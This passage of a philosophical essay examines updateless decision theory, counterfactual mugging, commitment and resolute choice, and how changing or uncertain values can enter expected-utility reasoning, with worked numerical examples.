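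This first version chose one output at a time, which caused trouble when an agent had to coordinate with itself. Imagine that someone copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must pick A or B without talking to the other, and both get $10 if they pick differently. Copy 1 cannot work out whether A is better without knowing what copy 2 will do, and copy 2 is in the same position. Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the agent choose a whole policy, such as A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as

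EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy, E is a complete history, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy for which this sum is greatest. When an input arrives, it looks up what that policy prescribes and needs no further calculation.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case for updateless choice is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, which was published a few months before Dai's post. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to 19 March 2009. The case involves Omega, an imaginary being who never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100 as a result. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

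| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Value before the toss | Value given tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The updateless agent pays, because paying if asked is the best policy as judged by the prior. An agent that conditionalizes on tails refuses, because it would lose $100 and gain nothing.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so you gain nothing by building a reputation. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you could not have signed a contract that would fine you for refusing. He even asks the reader to assume that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so few of your other selves receive the $10,000.

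LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum where Nesov and Dai posted, notes that causal and evidential decision theorists would both see the value of agreeing to pay before the toss, although their theories tell them to refuse once Omega has asked. One commenter argued from this that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being such a person means paying when asked. Another answered that the coin has already landed and that paying can't change the result. The first commenter is talking about which disposition is best to have, and the second about which act is best to perform. Here the best disposition does not lead to the best act, so the case does not by itself settle whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate dispositions or acts.

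A more everyday version in the comments appeals to fairness. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets remain, and one of them must win. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owe Bob $100, although the ticket is now worthless. But Bob is a friend who may do you another favour, and he did not make the prize depend on whether you would have repaid him. The feeling of owing him money is therefore weak evidence about whether to pay Omega.

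Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − p) is more than 10,000 × p, which requires p to be below about 0.33. When Omega turns up, an updateless agent knows it has not met No-mega, but it still uses the prior value of p because its policy determines what No-mega would have paid. Whether the agent pays Omega therefore depends on how likely it originally thought each kind of predictor was.

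### When the two methods agree

Most decisions do not involve predictors, and in most of them an updateless agent does exactly what an agent who conditionalizes would do. Let O₁, …, Oₙ be the observations the agent might make, exactly one of them in each state, and each with a prior credence above 0. Let f(Oᵢ) be the act that policy f prescribes after Oᵢ. Two conditions are enough for the methods to agree:

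- The agent's policy makes no difference to how likely each state is, or to what the agent observes in it.
- In a state where the agent observes Oᵢ, the outcome depends only on f(Oᵢ), and not on what f prescribes after other observations.

Write U(f, s) for the utility of the outcome in state s if the agent follows f. By the second condition, U(f, s) = U(f(Oᵢ), s) whenever the agent observes Oᵢ in s. Grouping the states by observation gives

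EU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f, s) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ) × [Σ_{s in Oᵢ} P(s | Oᵢ) × U(f(Oᵢ), s)]

The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the act f(Oᵢ), calculated with the credences the agent would have after conditionalizing on Oᵢ. Each act appears in only one term, and the agent can choose each act independently of the others, so the sum is greatest when every bracket is greatest. The policy that is best by the prior therefore prescribes, after each observation, an act that is best by the posterior. This is the agreement theorem. It also shows that the right side of Good's inequality, the value of deciding after a free inquiry, is the prior value of the best policy.

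Dai made the central point informally. An agent can leave a world out of its calculation if it never receives a certain input there and its output for that input has no effect there. It does not have to set that world's probability to 0 and rescale the others. Dai's approach is close to Pettigrew's truncated sum, but Pettigrew leaves out every world that conflicts with the evidence, while Dai keeps those where the agent's choice still makes a difference.

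Dai also shows how an updateless agent can learn. Someone draws balls one at a time, without putting them back, from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. It gets a logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true chance. Before the first draw, the best answer is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the agent's next answer affects its score only in the sequences that begin with red. In those sequences, four of the remaining nine balls are red, so the best policy is to say 4/9. Similarly, in the small offer case, an updateless agent who cares about accuracy will answer "0.01" if asked, after hearing an offer, how likely it is to be genuine. An agent can therefore keep its prior and still give up-to-date answers, as long as it chooses them by policy.

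Counterfactual mugging violates the second condition. Omega asks the agent for money only if the coin lands tails, but the agent gets $10,000 on heads only if it would have paid on tails. *Another attempt to explain UDT* makes explicit the puzzle's assumption that one decision affects both worlds. The first condition still holds because the agent's actions don't affect the coin.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes breaks the first condition. An accurate predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see that both are full, so taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the $1,000,000. But someone whose policy is to take both will almost never see two full boxes, so the policy of taking one is worth far more in advance. A mugger who approached only people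 he expected to pay would break the same condition.

The disagreement also arises when evidence makes the worlds that benefit from paying very improbable without ruling them out. *SUDT*, a post about a simplified updateless theory, calls a related case of this kind the "probably counterfactual mugging". For example, suppose you learn how Omega's coin landed from a report that is wrong 0.5 percent of the time. Omega asks for $100 whenever the report is "tails", and pays $10,000 on heads to anyone who would hand over the $100. As a policy, paying is still worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. After a report of tails, the credence in heads is 0.005, so an agent who counts only the worlds in which it gets that report values paying at 0.005 × 10,000 − 100 = −50.

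### Updating as ceasing to care

Two people who hear Omega's request can agree that the coin was fair and landed tails but still disagree about paying. On one reading, they disagree because the person who pays still cares about what happens on heads, while the person who refuses no longer does. Utility conditionalization formalizes this loss of concern by giving the same value to every outcome the evidence excludes. If the value of heads is set to 0, paying has an expected utility of −50 under the prior and refusing has an expected utility of 0. When the conditions of the agreement theorem hold, whether the agent still cares about excluded worlds makes no difference, because no remaining choice can affect them.

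In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai uses this idea to explain how an agent could come to care about itself more than others. He describes three designs:

- The agent values only what it perceives, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the rewards it receives as input.
- The agent has a fixed utility function over worlds, which includes a detailed description of the agent itself.
- The agent starts by caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

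Agents with the first or third design refuse to pay Omega. People can't have the second design from birth, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. Dai thinks it plausible that people have, or once had, the first or third design.

These agents have a reason to change themselves before the evidence comes in. In an example Dai gives in the comments, someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. An egoist who thinks he is equally likely to become either copy values the first option at 0.5 and the second at 1, so he wants the chooser to pick the second. After the copying, the chooser, still an egoist, takes the 1 unit for itself. Dai adds that a person in this position might preserve their present selfish values, or might decide that each narrowing of their concern was a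 mistake and undo them all, which would leave them with no selfish values.

In a later comment, Dai suggested something between caring fully about excluded worlds and not caring at all. Suppose Omega would pay only $101 on heads. By the prior, paying $100 on tails is still a good policy, with an expected gain of $0.50. But an agent that cares slightly less about the heads world than about its own might refuse. If d is the weight it gives the heads world relative to its own, it pays only if d is more than 100/101, or about 0.99. For the original prize of $10,000, it pays if d is above 0.01.

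Dai also raised the possibility of a utility function with two parts. The part that concerns other people would stay updateless, while the part that concerns the agent would change with its observations. If the $10,000 on heads would have gone to the agent, the self-regarding part no longer counts it after tails, so the agent keeps its $100. If the money would have gone to hungry strangers, the other-regarding part still counts it at half its value, and a sufficiently generous agent pays. This fits the thought that my own interests are those of the person I have turned out to be, while a stranger's interests matter regardless of my point of view. The agent's earlier and later selves would still conflict, because before the toss the agent would pay to make its later self hand over the $100 even when the prize is for the agent.

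A symmetrical variant of Nesov's case, from a forum discussion, gives the best reason to keep caring about excluded worlds. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who still cares about the other world pays either way and is certain to end up with $9,900, while someone who has stopped caring refuses either way and gets nothing. The updateless policy is better in every world, so it is hard to dismiss the gain as imaginary. In Nesov's original case, the policy does lose $100 in one of the two worlds, so a person could reasonably find only the symmetrical case convincing.

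### A prior that may be wrong

Paying Omega makes sense only if you should act on the prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* discusses where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. You never had a credence of 0.5 in tails for this coin, since you heard about the coin and the result together. The 0.5 is the credence you would have had at an imagined moment when you knew the rules but not the outcome. If the imagined moment came a little later, once you knew the result, your credence in tails would be 1 and paying would be worth −100.

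*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* takes the objection further. If a rational agent should keep every commitment it would have made earlier, it is unclear how far back to go. Some updateless theorists go back to before the agent existed, when it could have known only what pure reason might tell it. The post argues that priors are just mistaken beliefs unless they capture something about reality. People who start with different reasonable priors and conditionalize tend to agree in the end, but an updateless agent may follow a bad strategy forever because of something it got wrong at the start. In Dai's version, the agent also keeps its early credences about mathematics, so even a mistake in arithmetic could do permanent damage.

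The agreement theorem limits this objection. An updateless agent with a poor prior about an urn will improve its predictions as balls come out, just as a conditionalizer would. Its mistakes persist after contrary evidence only where its acts make a difference in worlds that the evidence has ruled out, or affect what it observes. A broad prior may contain many such worlds, though. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to choose as a conditionalizer would. Suppose the agent's prior gives equal credence to living on Earth, where Omega will play its game, and to living in Lizard World. Paying Omega is worth 0.5 × 4,950 and refusing is worth half the lizards' reward, so if the reward is above 4,950, the agent refuses even after seeing that it is on Earth. If the credence in Lizard World is only 0.001, a reward of 5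 million is enough to make it refuse.

One commenter replied that ordinary Bayesians have this problem too, since they might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski accepted the comparison but thought that updateless agents are worse off, because they have the lizard problem as well as the apple problem, and an updating agent's remedies do not help with the lizard problem. Another commenter pointed out that for every world that rewards refusing there might be one that rewards paying. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often imaginary lizards would influence the agent's choice, though he doubted that everything would cancel. That seems right, because exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and with large enough rewards even a small imbalance would be enough to change the choice.

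*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism* recommends a more conventional approach, in which an agent uses everything it knows now to choose a policy for the future. Such an agent would commit today to paying Omega if a coin tossed tomorrow lands tails, but would not pay for a coin it already knew had landed tails. It would ignore the lizards once it knew it was on Earth. According to the post, however, this only moves the problem to the agent's first moments, since an agent that can rewrite itself might commit to a policy before it has learned anything.

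### Demski's open-minded version

Demski thinks an agent should be updateless about some things for a while but eventually learn from its evidence. To show why, he has Omega come back every week and ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Each time, Omega says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid $10,000 every week to someone who kept paying. By the prior, each payment has the same expected gain as the first, $4,950, so the updateless agent pays $5,200 a year for as long as it lives. Demski expects that many readers who would happily pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week. He thinks they may feel worse still if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because then the other outcome was never mathematically possible.

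He offers two conditions that a learning agent might meet. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be that prior conditionalized on the first n observations.

- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to Pₙ.
- Eventual Learning: at each time, the agent makes updateless choices using some Pₙ from its past or present, and n grows without limit as time goes on.

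The first condition requires the recommendations of P₀, P₁ and all later credences to eventually agree. In the weekly mugging they never do, because P₀ always favours paying, while the credences that include tails always favour refusing. An agent can satisfy Learning-UDT only if it does not face games like this, or has a prior that gives them too little weight to matter.

Eventual Learning lets the agent abandon old priors. For example, an agent might always choose by the credences it had 100 weeks ago. If it learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails, it pays for 100 weeks, a total of $10,000, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the news of each toss is always too recent to affect the agent's choice, so it keeps paying and gains $4,950 a week on average. This behavior seems closer to what most people who sympathize with paying would want. But the condition doesn't specify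 the delay, and an agent that conditionalizes immediately also satisfies it. Demski would like the delay to be long enough that the agent pays when Omega tosses a new coin each week.

In a dialogue, Demski raises the obvious objection to his own proposal, which is that an agent who plans to stop paying will conflict with its earlier self. Judged by the prior, it would be better never to stop, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself as fully updateless before it starts learning. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post in favour of updating, makes a related argument. If agents that can modify themselves usually choose to become updateless, most future decisions will be updateless, and it would be strange if almost nobody used the right way to reason. But an agent that rewrites itself today does so using everything it has learned so far, so it would fix its current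 credences in place rather than the ones it started with.

Demski replies that nobody has proved a fully updateless agent would want to stay updateless. He also denies that a reason based on the prior is always a good reason. When philosophers set a puzzle about a fair coin, they stipulate that the prior is correct, but a real agent has to find out what situation it is in. He imagines designers who know exactly what humans value and want an AI to choose updatelessly on their behalf. They have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates but can't tell which is right. Surely they would want the AI to find out and use the right one, even if choosing by an equal mixture of the two would lead it to do something else. Demski thinks people are in much the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

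This is a good argument for revising a prior that one has come to think was a mistake. It is a less convincing reason to stop paying Omega, since learning that a fair coin landed tails does not suggest that 0.5 was the wrong prior credence. One of the people who first proposed open-minded updatelessness commented on the post that their version revised the prior only when the agent became aware of new possibilities or thought further about how to set priors. Such an agent could reject Lizard World on reflection and still pay Omega every week. Another commenter would keep a fixed prior for physical facts but learn about mathematics in the ordinary way, and so would pay when the bet is on a coin but eventually refuse when it is on a digit of pi.

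Demski also considers treating the prior as the result of a bargain between hypotheses. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times, always for the same coin. If you agree twice, you end up with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails. The product of these amounts is 6,150,000, the highest for any number of payments. Agreeing three times gives 6,100,000, and agreeing every time gives 0. Maximizing such a product is a standard solution to bargaining problems, due to John Nash, so bargaining could explain why it makes sense to pay for a while and then stop. But the calculation assumes that each side would have nothing if the talks failed. If each side would instead keep its $500, the tails side would lose money with every payment and would never agree to one. Demski acknowledges that the heads side has nothing to offer in return, and he can only vaguely suggest a larger bargain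 that would include both.

### Resolute choice

Academic philosophers were discussing whether to stick to plans long before Nesov's post. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out, even when someone without a plan would prefer a different act. Hammond's naive Odysseus hits the rocks, and his sophisticated Odysseus never hears the song. A resolute Odysseus would sail close without any ropes, hear the song and steer past, because he had decided to. McClennen rejects the premise, which Hammond called almost a tautology, that what is acceptable at a choice point depends only on what lies ahead. An updateless agent rejects it too, since it hands over $100 after hearing "tails", when nothing that lies ahead favours doing so.

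Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne draw a different lesson from the value of commitment in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). In one puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster. She likes apple, but if she eats infinitely many slices, God will expel her from the garden. One slice can't change whether she eats finitely or infinitely many, so she does better to eat each slice, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way every time, she is expelled. She could avoid this if she were able to bind herself to stop after, say, a thousand slices. Arntzenius and his colleagues think that Eve's choices can be perfectly rational even though she would benefit from being able to bind herself. On this view, someone asked for $100 after the toss could wish they had been able to commit themselves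 and still be right to refuse.

Schwarz takes a similar line in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his review of a paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a close relative of Dai's theory. They point out that people who take only one of two transparent boxes usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Schwarz grants this but thinks taking both is still rational, because it gets you $1,000 more whatever the boxes contain. He objects to judging a choice by how well people disposed to make it tend to do. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make the updateless verdicts easier to accept by giving them a separate source, something like cooperation with one's past self. People sometimes keep a resolution out of loyalty to their past self, without necessarily thinking it is the best way to get what they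 want now.

McClennen's agent has actually made a plan, though, and under Nesov's stipulations nobody who meets Omega has made one, because their past self never heard of the game. Someone who paid out of loyalty to that past self would be keeping a resolution that the past self would have made if asked. The difference also affects how vulnerable each theory is to a bad prior. Someone who makes a plan uses the credences they hold after learning what the plan is about, and can reconsider if something happens that the plan did not allow for. An updateless agent has to rely on credences from before it knew there was anything to plan for.

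## Values that change with learning

An updateless agent needs both a prior and a utility function to judge its policies. The AI researcher Richard Ngo finds the need for a utility function suspicious in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of brief forum posts. The agent goes back to a state in which it may not know who or where it is, yet is still supposed to know exactly what it wants. A person who forgot their family, country and trade would probably also lose track of much of what they care about.

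### Ngo's proposals

Ngo criticizes UDT2, a version of updateless decision theory for agents with limited time to think. An agent that now knows Y and has utility function U returns to an earlier state of knowledge X. It briefly searches for the policy that maximizes expected U given X, then does what that policy prescribes for Y. The earlier agent has less information and less time, but it uses the later agent's utility function.

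If the earlier agent doesn't get U, it has nothing to maximize. Ngo first suggests that it could choose a policy that takes its later utility function and later knowledge as inputs, and that does well by the various utility functions it might come to have. But the agent would then have to add up the utilities of different possible agents, and Ngo sees no canonical way to do this. Most decisions don't raise this problem, because the policy can have each possible later self do what is best by its own values. The problem arises in cases like counterfactual mugging, where what one possible self does affects how well another fares.

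Ngo next proposed that the earlier agent choose a rule for learning values together with its policy. The rule, V, would turn each later state of knowledge into a utility function and make these functions comparable. The agent would pick the pair whose policy best satisfied the values that V produced. Ngo withdrew this proposal in an edit to the same post. He did not explain why, but an agent free to choose both could choose values by which everything that happens is perfect, and then follow any policy.

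Ngo's alternative proposal returns the agent to an earlier set of preferences, U′, as well as earlier knowledge. U′ includes preferences about how its values should develop, such as a young person's wish to become more patient and never to become a gambler. The agent then picks the policy and the learning rule that are best by U′. Ngo admits that it seems odd for an earlier self to order a change in one's utility function, but asks whether this is any odder than ordering a change of policy, since everyone acquired their values through some process. He says he hasn't thought about the proposal very much and mainly came away suspicious of the whole idea of going back to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

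U′ prevents the agent from choosing values that are trivially easy to satisfy, but it is a fixed utility function, so Ngo's original question applies to it too. An agent that doesn't know who it is might plausibly have a few general preferences about how to learn, but the fewer it has, the less they guide its actions.

One commenter replied that the early updateless theorists assumed an agent with a single, unchanging preference. They saw going back to earlier knowledge as a way to preserve that preference, and a "current" utility function that differed from it as a bug. Ngo agreed about the history and said he was looking for an alternative. The commenter didn't explain how the earliest agent came to have a preference worth preserving.

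Another commenter proposed avoiding the problem by treating U as an unknown quantity that the agent wants to maximize. Dogs and apples would then be valuable only as ways of getting U, and the agent might discover that dogs provide a lot of it. Ngo objected that nobody can observe U, so the agent needs a rule for inferring it from experience, which is what V was for. The commenter replied that one could fix such a rule at the start and treat its results as another kind of observation, without changing updateless theory. But the commenter thought this described real people poorly, since they build up their values slowly while their concepts are also changing.

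A later comment in the thread describes a mind as a collection of parts that vote on what to do. Making a commitment means letting one part keep its vote but stop learning. For instance, someone who learned as a child to obey out of fear may keep obeying as an adult despite having better options. Such a part can be useful, since people who get very angry when mistreated are harder to mistreat. But it stopped learning before the person knew the alternatives, which is also the main complaint about an updateless agent with a bad prior.

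### Debts to the values one might have had

Ngo gives an example to show what his view might require. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. In world P, the reverse is true. You care only about paperclips, and you find yourself in L. Someone who cares only about lollipops tells you that, before learning which world he was in, he committed to giving all his resources to paperclip-lovers in P, as long as they gave him all of theirs in L. He now wants you to give him all of yours.

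Suppose you each have enough resources to make ten of the easy thing or one of the hard thing, and each world had a prior credence of 0.5.

| | Paperclips in L (0.5) | Paperclips in P (0.5) | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| You keep your resources | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| You both honour the deal | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The stranger's figures are the same, with lollipops in place of paperclips and the worlds reversed. By the prior, the deal nearly doubles what each of you can expect, so under updateless theory you should give up your paperclip, as Ngo notes. But by your posterior, it is your only paperclip and you would get nothing in return. You lose 1 paperclip in L and gain 10 in P, so the deal is worth making whenever your prior credence in P was above 1/11, not just when it was 1/2.

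The example also works without the stranger, using a single agent that will come to love paperclips in L and lollipops in P, so it always wants whatever is harder to make. If it follows its taste, it makes one paperclip in L or one lollipop in P. If it makes whatever is easy, it makes ten lollipops in L or ten paperclips in P. A paperclip-lover who counts the paperclips in both worlds gets an average of 0.5 from the first policy and 5 from the second. A lollipop-lover who counts lollipops gets the same averages. So the paperclip-lover in L should make lollipops, for the sake of the agent it would have been in P.

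But this depends on what the agent wanted before it had either taste. If it wanted each world to contain what it would come to love in that world, following its taste scores 1 in both worlds and making the easy thing scores 0 in both. It then has no reason to give up what it loves for the sake of the self it might have been in the other world. Updateless theory doesn't determine which original preference the agent should have had.

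Ngo would not give in to every such demand. If someone who wanted to maximize pain pointed out that pain is much easier to create here than pleasure, and asked for everything you own, Ngo says it would be "nuts to agree". A paperclip-lover is indifferent to lollipops, but someone who values pleasure considers pain worse than nothing. Suppose each unit of pain cancels a unit of pleasure, and the other numbers stay the same. In the world where pain is easy to create, honouring a deal like the stranger's means you lose 1 unit of pleasure and add 10 units of pain, a loss of 11. In the world where pleasure is easy to create, the other party makes 10 units of pleasure instead of 1 unit of pain, a gain of 11, so at even odds the deal has an expected value of zero.

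If your prior credence that pleasure is easy was 0.6, however, the deal was worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 11 = 2.2, and an updateless agent would have to honour it. Anyone who thinks you should refuse the deal regardless of the prior needs a reason that doesn't come from expected utility. The commenter who had proposed treating U as an unknown quantity concluded more broadly that expected-value calculations work for narrow questions where one's values are already settled, but fail here. The commenter also thought that an agent that avoids such deals by never having extreme beliefs has only moved the problem into how it forms beliefs.

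### A fixed utility function over unknown values

The suggestion about an unknown U is a version of the standard way to fit changing values into orthodox theory. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, discusses artificial agents that learn moral facts as well as ordinary ones. One way to model such an agent is to give it a probability distribution over values, which it updates on new information.

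Let U₁, U₂ and so on be the candidate utility functions, and let pᵢ be the agent's credence that Uᵢ is the right one. If this question is independent of the facts about the world, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ pᵢ × EUᵢ(A)

where EUᵢ(A) is the expected utility of A according to Uᵢ. Suppose a diner is choosing between beef stew and lentils. On U₁, only human pleasure matters, and the stew is worth 10 and the lentils 6. On U₂, the suffering of cattle matters too, and the stew is worth −20 while the lentils are still worth 6. If the diner's credence in U₂ is 0.1, the stew is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the diner has the stew. If a book on ethics raises that credence to 0.2, the stew is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the diner has the lentils.

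We can describe the diner's apparent change in values without altering any utility function. The higher-level function assigns each world the utility that the correct candidate gives it, and the book changed only the diner's credences about which candidate is correct. On this description, learning about values is a kind of learning about facts, and Good's theorem on free information applies to it.

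Treating a change in values as learning which candidate utility function is correct makes sense only if something determines which one is correct. That could be a moral fact, or what the agent would endorse after long reflection. If "correct" means only "whatever I end up valuing", the agent has a reason to interfere with its own learning. For example, a teenager might be choosing between two groups of friends, knowing that she will adopt the values of whichever group she spends the summer with. One group values wealth, which she is unlikely ever to have, and the other values lying on the beach. She should choose the beach group if she wants to satisfy whatever values she ends up with. But if she wants to live by the right values and is unsure what they are, the fact that she would come to value lying on the beach is no evidence that she should.

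### The missing exchange rate

The formula for V(A) also requires the candidate functions to share a scale. Multiplying an agent's only utility function by a million doesn't change its choices, but doing the same to one of two functions in a weighted sum gives that function far more influence over the result.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in utility function U₁ and 0.01 in U₂. Act A has utility 1 under U₁ and 0 under U₂, and act B has the reverse. A's expected utility is then 0.99 and B's is 0.01. Multiplying U₂ by a million doesn't change how it ranks gambles, but it raises B's expected utility to 10,000. Any factor above 99 makes the agent prefer B. Evidence against U₂ does not help much, because with a factor of a million the agent must lower its credence in U₂ to about one in a million before it prefers A again.

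This is a form of Pascal's mugging in which the agent's own possible values take the place of the mugger. Pascal could doubt that the mugger would deliver 10¹⁸ happy days, because that is a question of fact. But the factor of a million comes from a choice of units, so no evidence could count for or against it.

One natural remedy is to pick something that has value under both candidate utility functions and use it as the common unit, but the choice of unit can change the answer. Suppose a dog's happy day is worth a tenth of a human's under U₁ and the same as a human's under U₂. An agent with credence 0.5 in each must choose between one happy day for a human and three for a dog.

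| Common unit | One human day | Three dog days | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human day is worth 1 on both | 1 | 3 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.65 | The dog |
| A dog day is worth 0.1 on both | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.3 | The human |

Under U₂, dogs matter more than we thought if the human day is the unit, but humans matter less than we thought if the dog day is the unit. The choice between dollars and yen as a fixed standard of value raised the same problem.

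Another remedy is to rescale each function so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. Then neither candidate can dominate just because it was written in smaller units. But each candidate's influence depends on which outcomes are on the list. If someone adds an outcome that is a thousand times better than any other under U₂, U₂ loses nearly all its influence over everyday choices, although the agent has learned nothing new about them. And a function with no upper limit has no best outcome to set at 1. I think treating values as unknown facts explains how they can change with evidence, but leaves out the common scale the agent needs in order to act on them.

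### Working out what one already values

In the formula above, every candidate utility function is complete from the start, and learning only shifts credence among them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model something closer to ordinary reflection, in which people notice a distinction they had missed and find that they care about it. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild, and at first each sees only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. After some thought, they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Sharing the orange" covers several acts, including one that gives both people what they want.

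Jeffrey's theory suits this idea because its propositions can always be divided further. The agent begins with a coarse set of propositions and a list of acts. To refine an act A is to split it into two more specific acts, "A in way B₁" and "A in way B₂", where the agent had not previously considered the difference. Afterwards the agent has utilities u₁ and u₂ for the two, and a credence q that A would have turned out the first way. Before refining, the agent doesn't know these three numbers but has expectations about them. London and Mohseni make two assumptions about those expectations:

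- Refinement reflection: the present utility of A equals its expected utility after refinement, so U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].
- Refinement uncertainty: the agent gives some credence to the possibility that u₁ and u₂ differ.

They prove that if A is the agent's best act, and refining it doesn't itself reduce utility, the expected gain from refining it is strictly positive. When two numbers differ, any average that gives some weight to both is lower than the larger number. So the better version of A has a higher utility than the average of the two whenever u₁ and u₂ differ, and the same utility when they are equal. The first assumption makes the expected average equal to U₀(A), and the second gives the agent some credence that u₁ and u₂ differ. The expected value of the better version is therefore higher than U₀(A). In Good's theorem free information can have zero value, but here any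 difference the agent discovers is useful because the agent can choose either version.

Suppose sharing the orange is worth 5 to the arborist. Her credence is 0.5 that reflection will reveal no important difference between ways of sharing. Otherwise she will find that getting the seeds is worth 8 and the rind 2, and that an unplanned split was equally likely to go either way. Her present value of 5 meets the first assumption, since 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2) = 5. If she reflects and then chooses, she can expect 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5, so reflection is worth up to 1.5 to her. London and Mohseni also show that if each refinement has the same disutility, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should keep refining until the next expected gain is less than that disutility.

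Refinement can sometimes make a common scale unnecessary. Suppose someone values honesty and kindness, has no idea how to trade them off, and must decide whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad. Telling him scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and keeping quiet scores 3 and 6. On reflection, "telling him" could mean telling him bluntly at a party, which scores 8 and −3, or gently in private, which scores 8 and 7. The private talk beats keeping quiet on both counts, so it is the better choice whatever the relative importance of honesty and kindness. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing an option like this, provided the agent doesn't rule such options out in advance. But an agent whose possible values really do conflict will still need a common scale.

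The first assumption excludes the woman who expected a survey to end her attachment to her house, because she values keeping the house more now than she expects to afterwards. But it still allows some changes that have nothing to do with reflection. Someone might value a walk round the lake at 5 and never have thought about which direction to take. A hypnotist offers to toss a coin and make her value one direction at 10 and the other at 0. If she is equally likely to take either direction, the average is still 5, so both assumptions hold. Under the theorem, the hypnosis then has an expected gain of 5, although nothing about the walk will have improved.

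London and Mohseni say their model is about specifying more precisely the commitments an agent already endorses, which the hypnotist's coin does not do. But the two assumptions do not include this restriction, which is part of their interpretation. The theorem measures the gain by the refined utilities, so it supports reflection only for someone who already has reason to trust the values that reflection produces.

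### Choosing who to become

London and Mohseni distinguish their subject from experiences that transform what a person wants, which the philosopher L. A. Paul examines in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting a durian for the first time, teach people something they could not have learned any other way. Others also change what people care about. Having a child often does both, and so would becoming a vampire, one of Paul's examples. Someone deciding whether to become one cannot know what it is like, and the vampires who recommend it judge it by the values they acquired as vampires. Paul concludes that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be. She suggests they can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

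Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that not knowing the utility of an outcome is no worse than not knowing any other fact. Suppose a woman thinks that having a child would be worth 12 to her with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, and that remaining childless would be worth 7. Having a child then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 1 = 7.6, so she should have one. Her credences could come from the reports of parents who resemble her. Paul worries that a person who lets statistics decide in this way is not choosing authentically, from her own point of view. That is a serious worry about how to live, but it does not show that the calculation is irrational.

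The calculation assumes that the woman has a single utility function and is uncertain what it is. If having a child would change her values, she also has to decide whether her present values or her later ones should count. Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that she should use a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities.

For example, a violinist is deciding whether to take a job in a bank. She knows that a few years there would make her care more about money, and that a few years of playing for a living would somewhat dull her love of music.

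| | Weight | Playing music | Working in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her past self | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Her present self | 0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| Her later self on that path | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Weighted average | | 6.9 | 5.6 |

By these weights, she should keep playing. If she ignored her past self and kept the other two weights in the same proportion, music would be worth about 6.1 and the bank job 7, so she should take the job.

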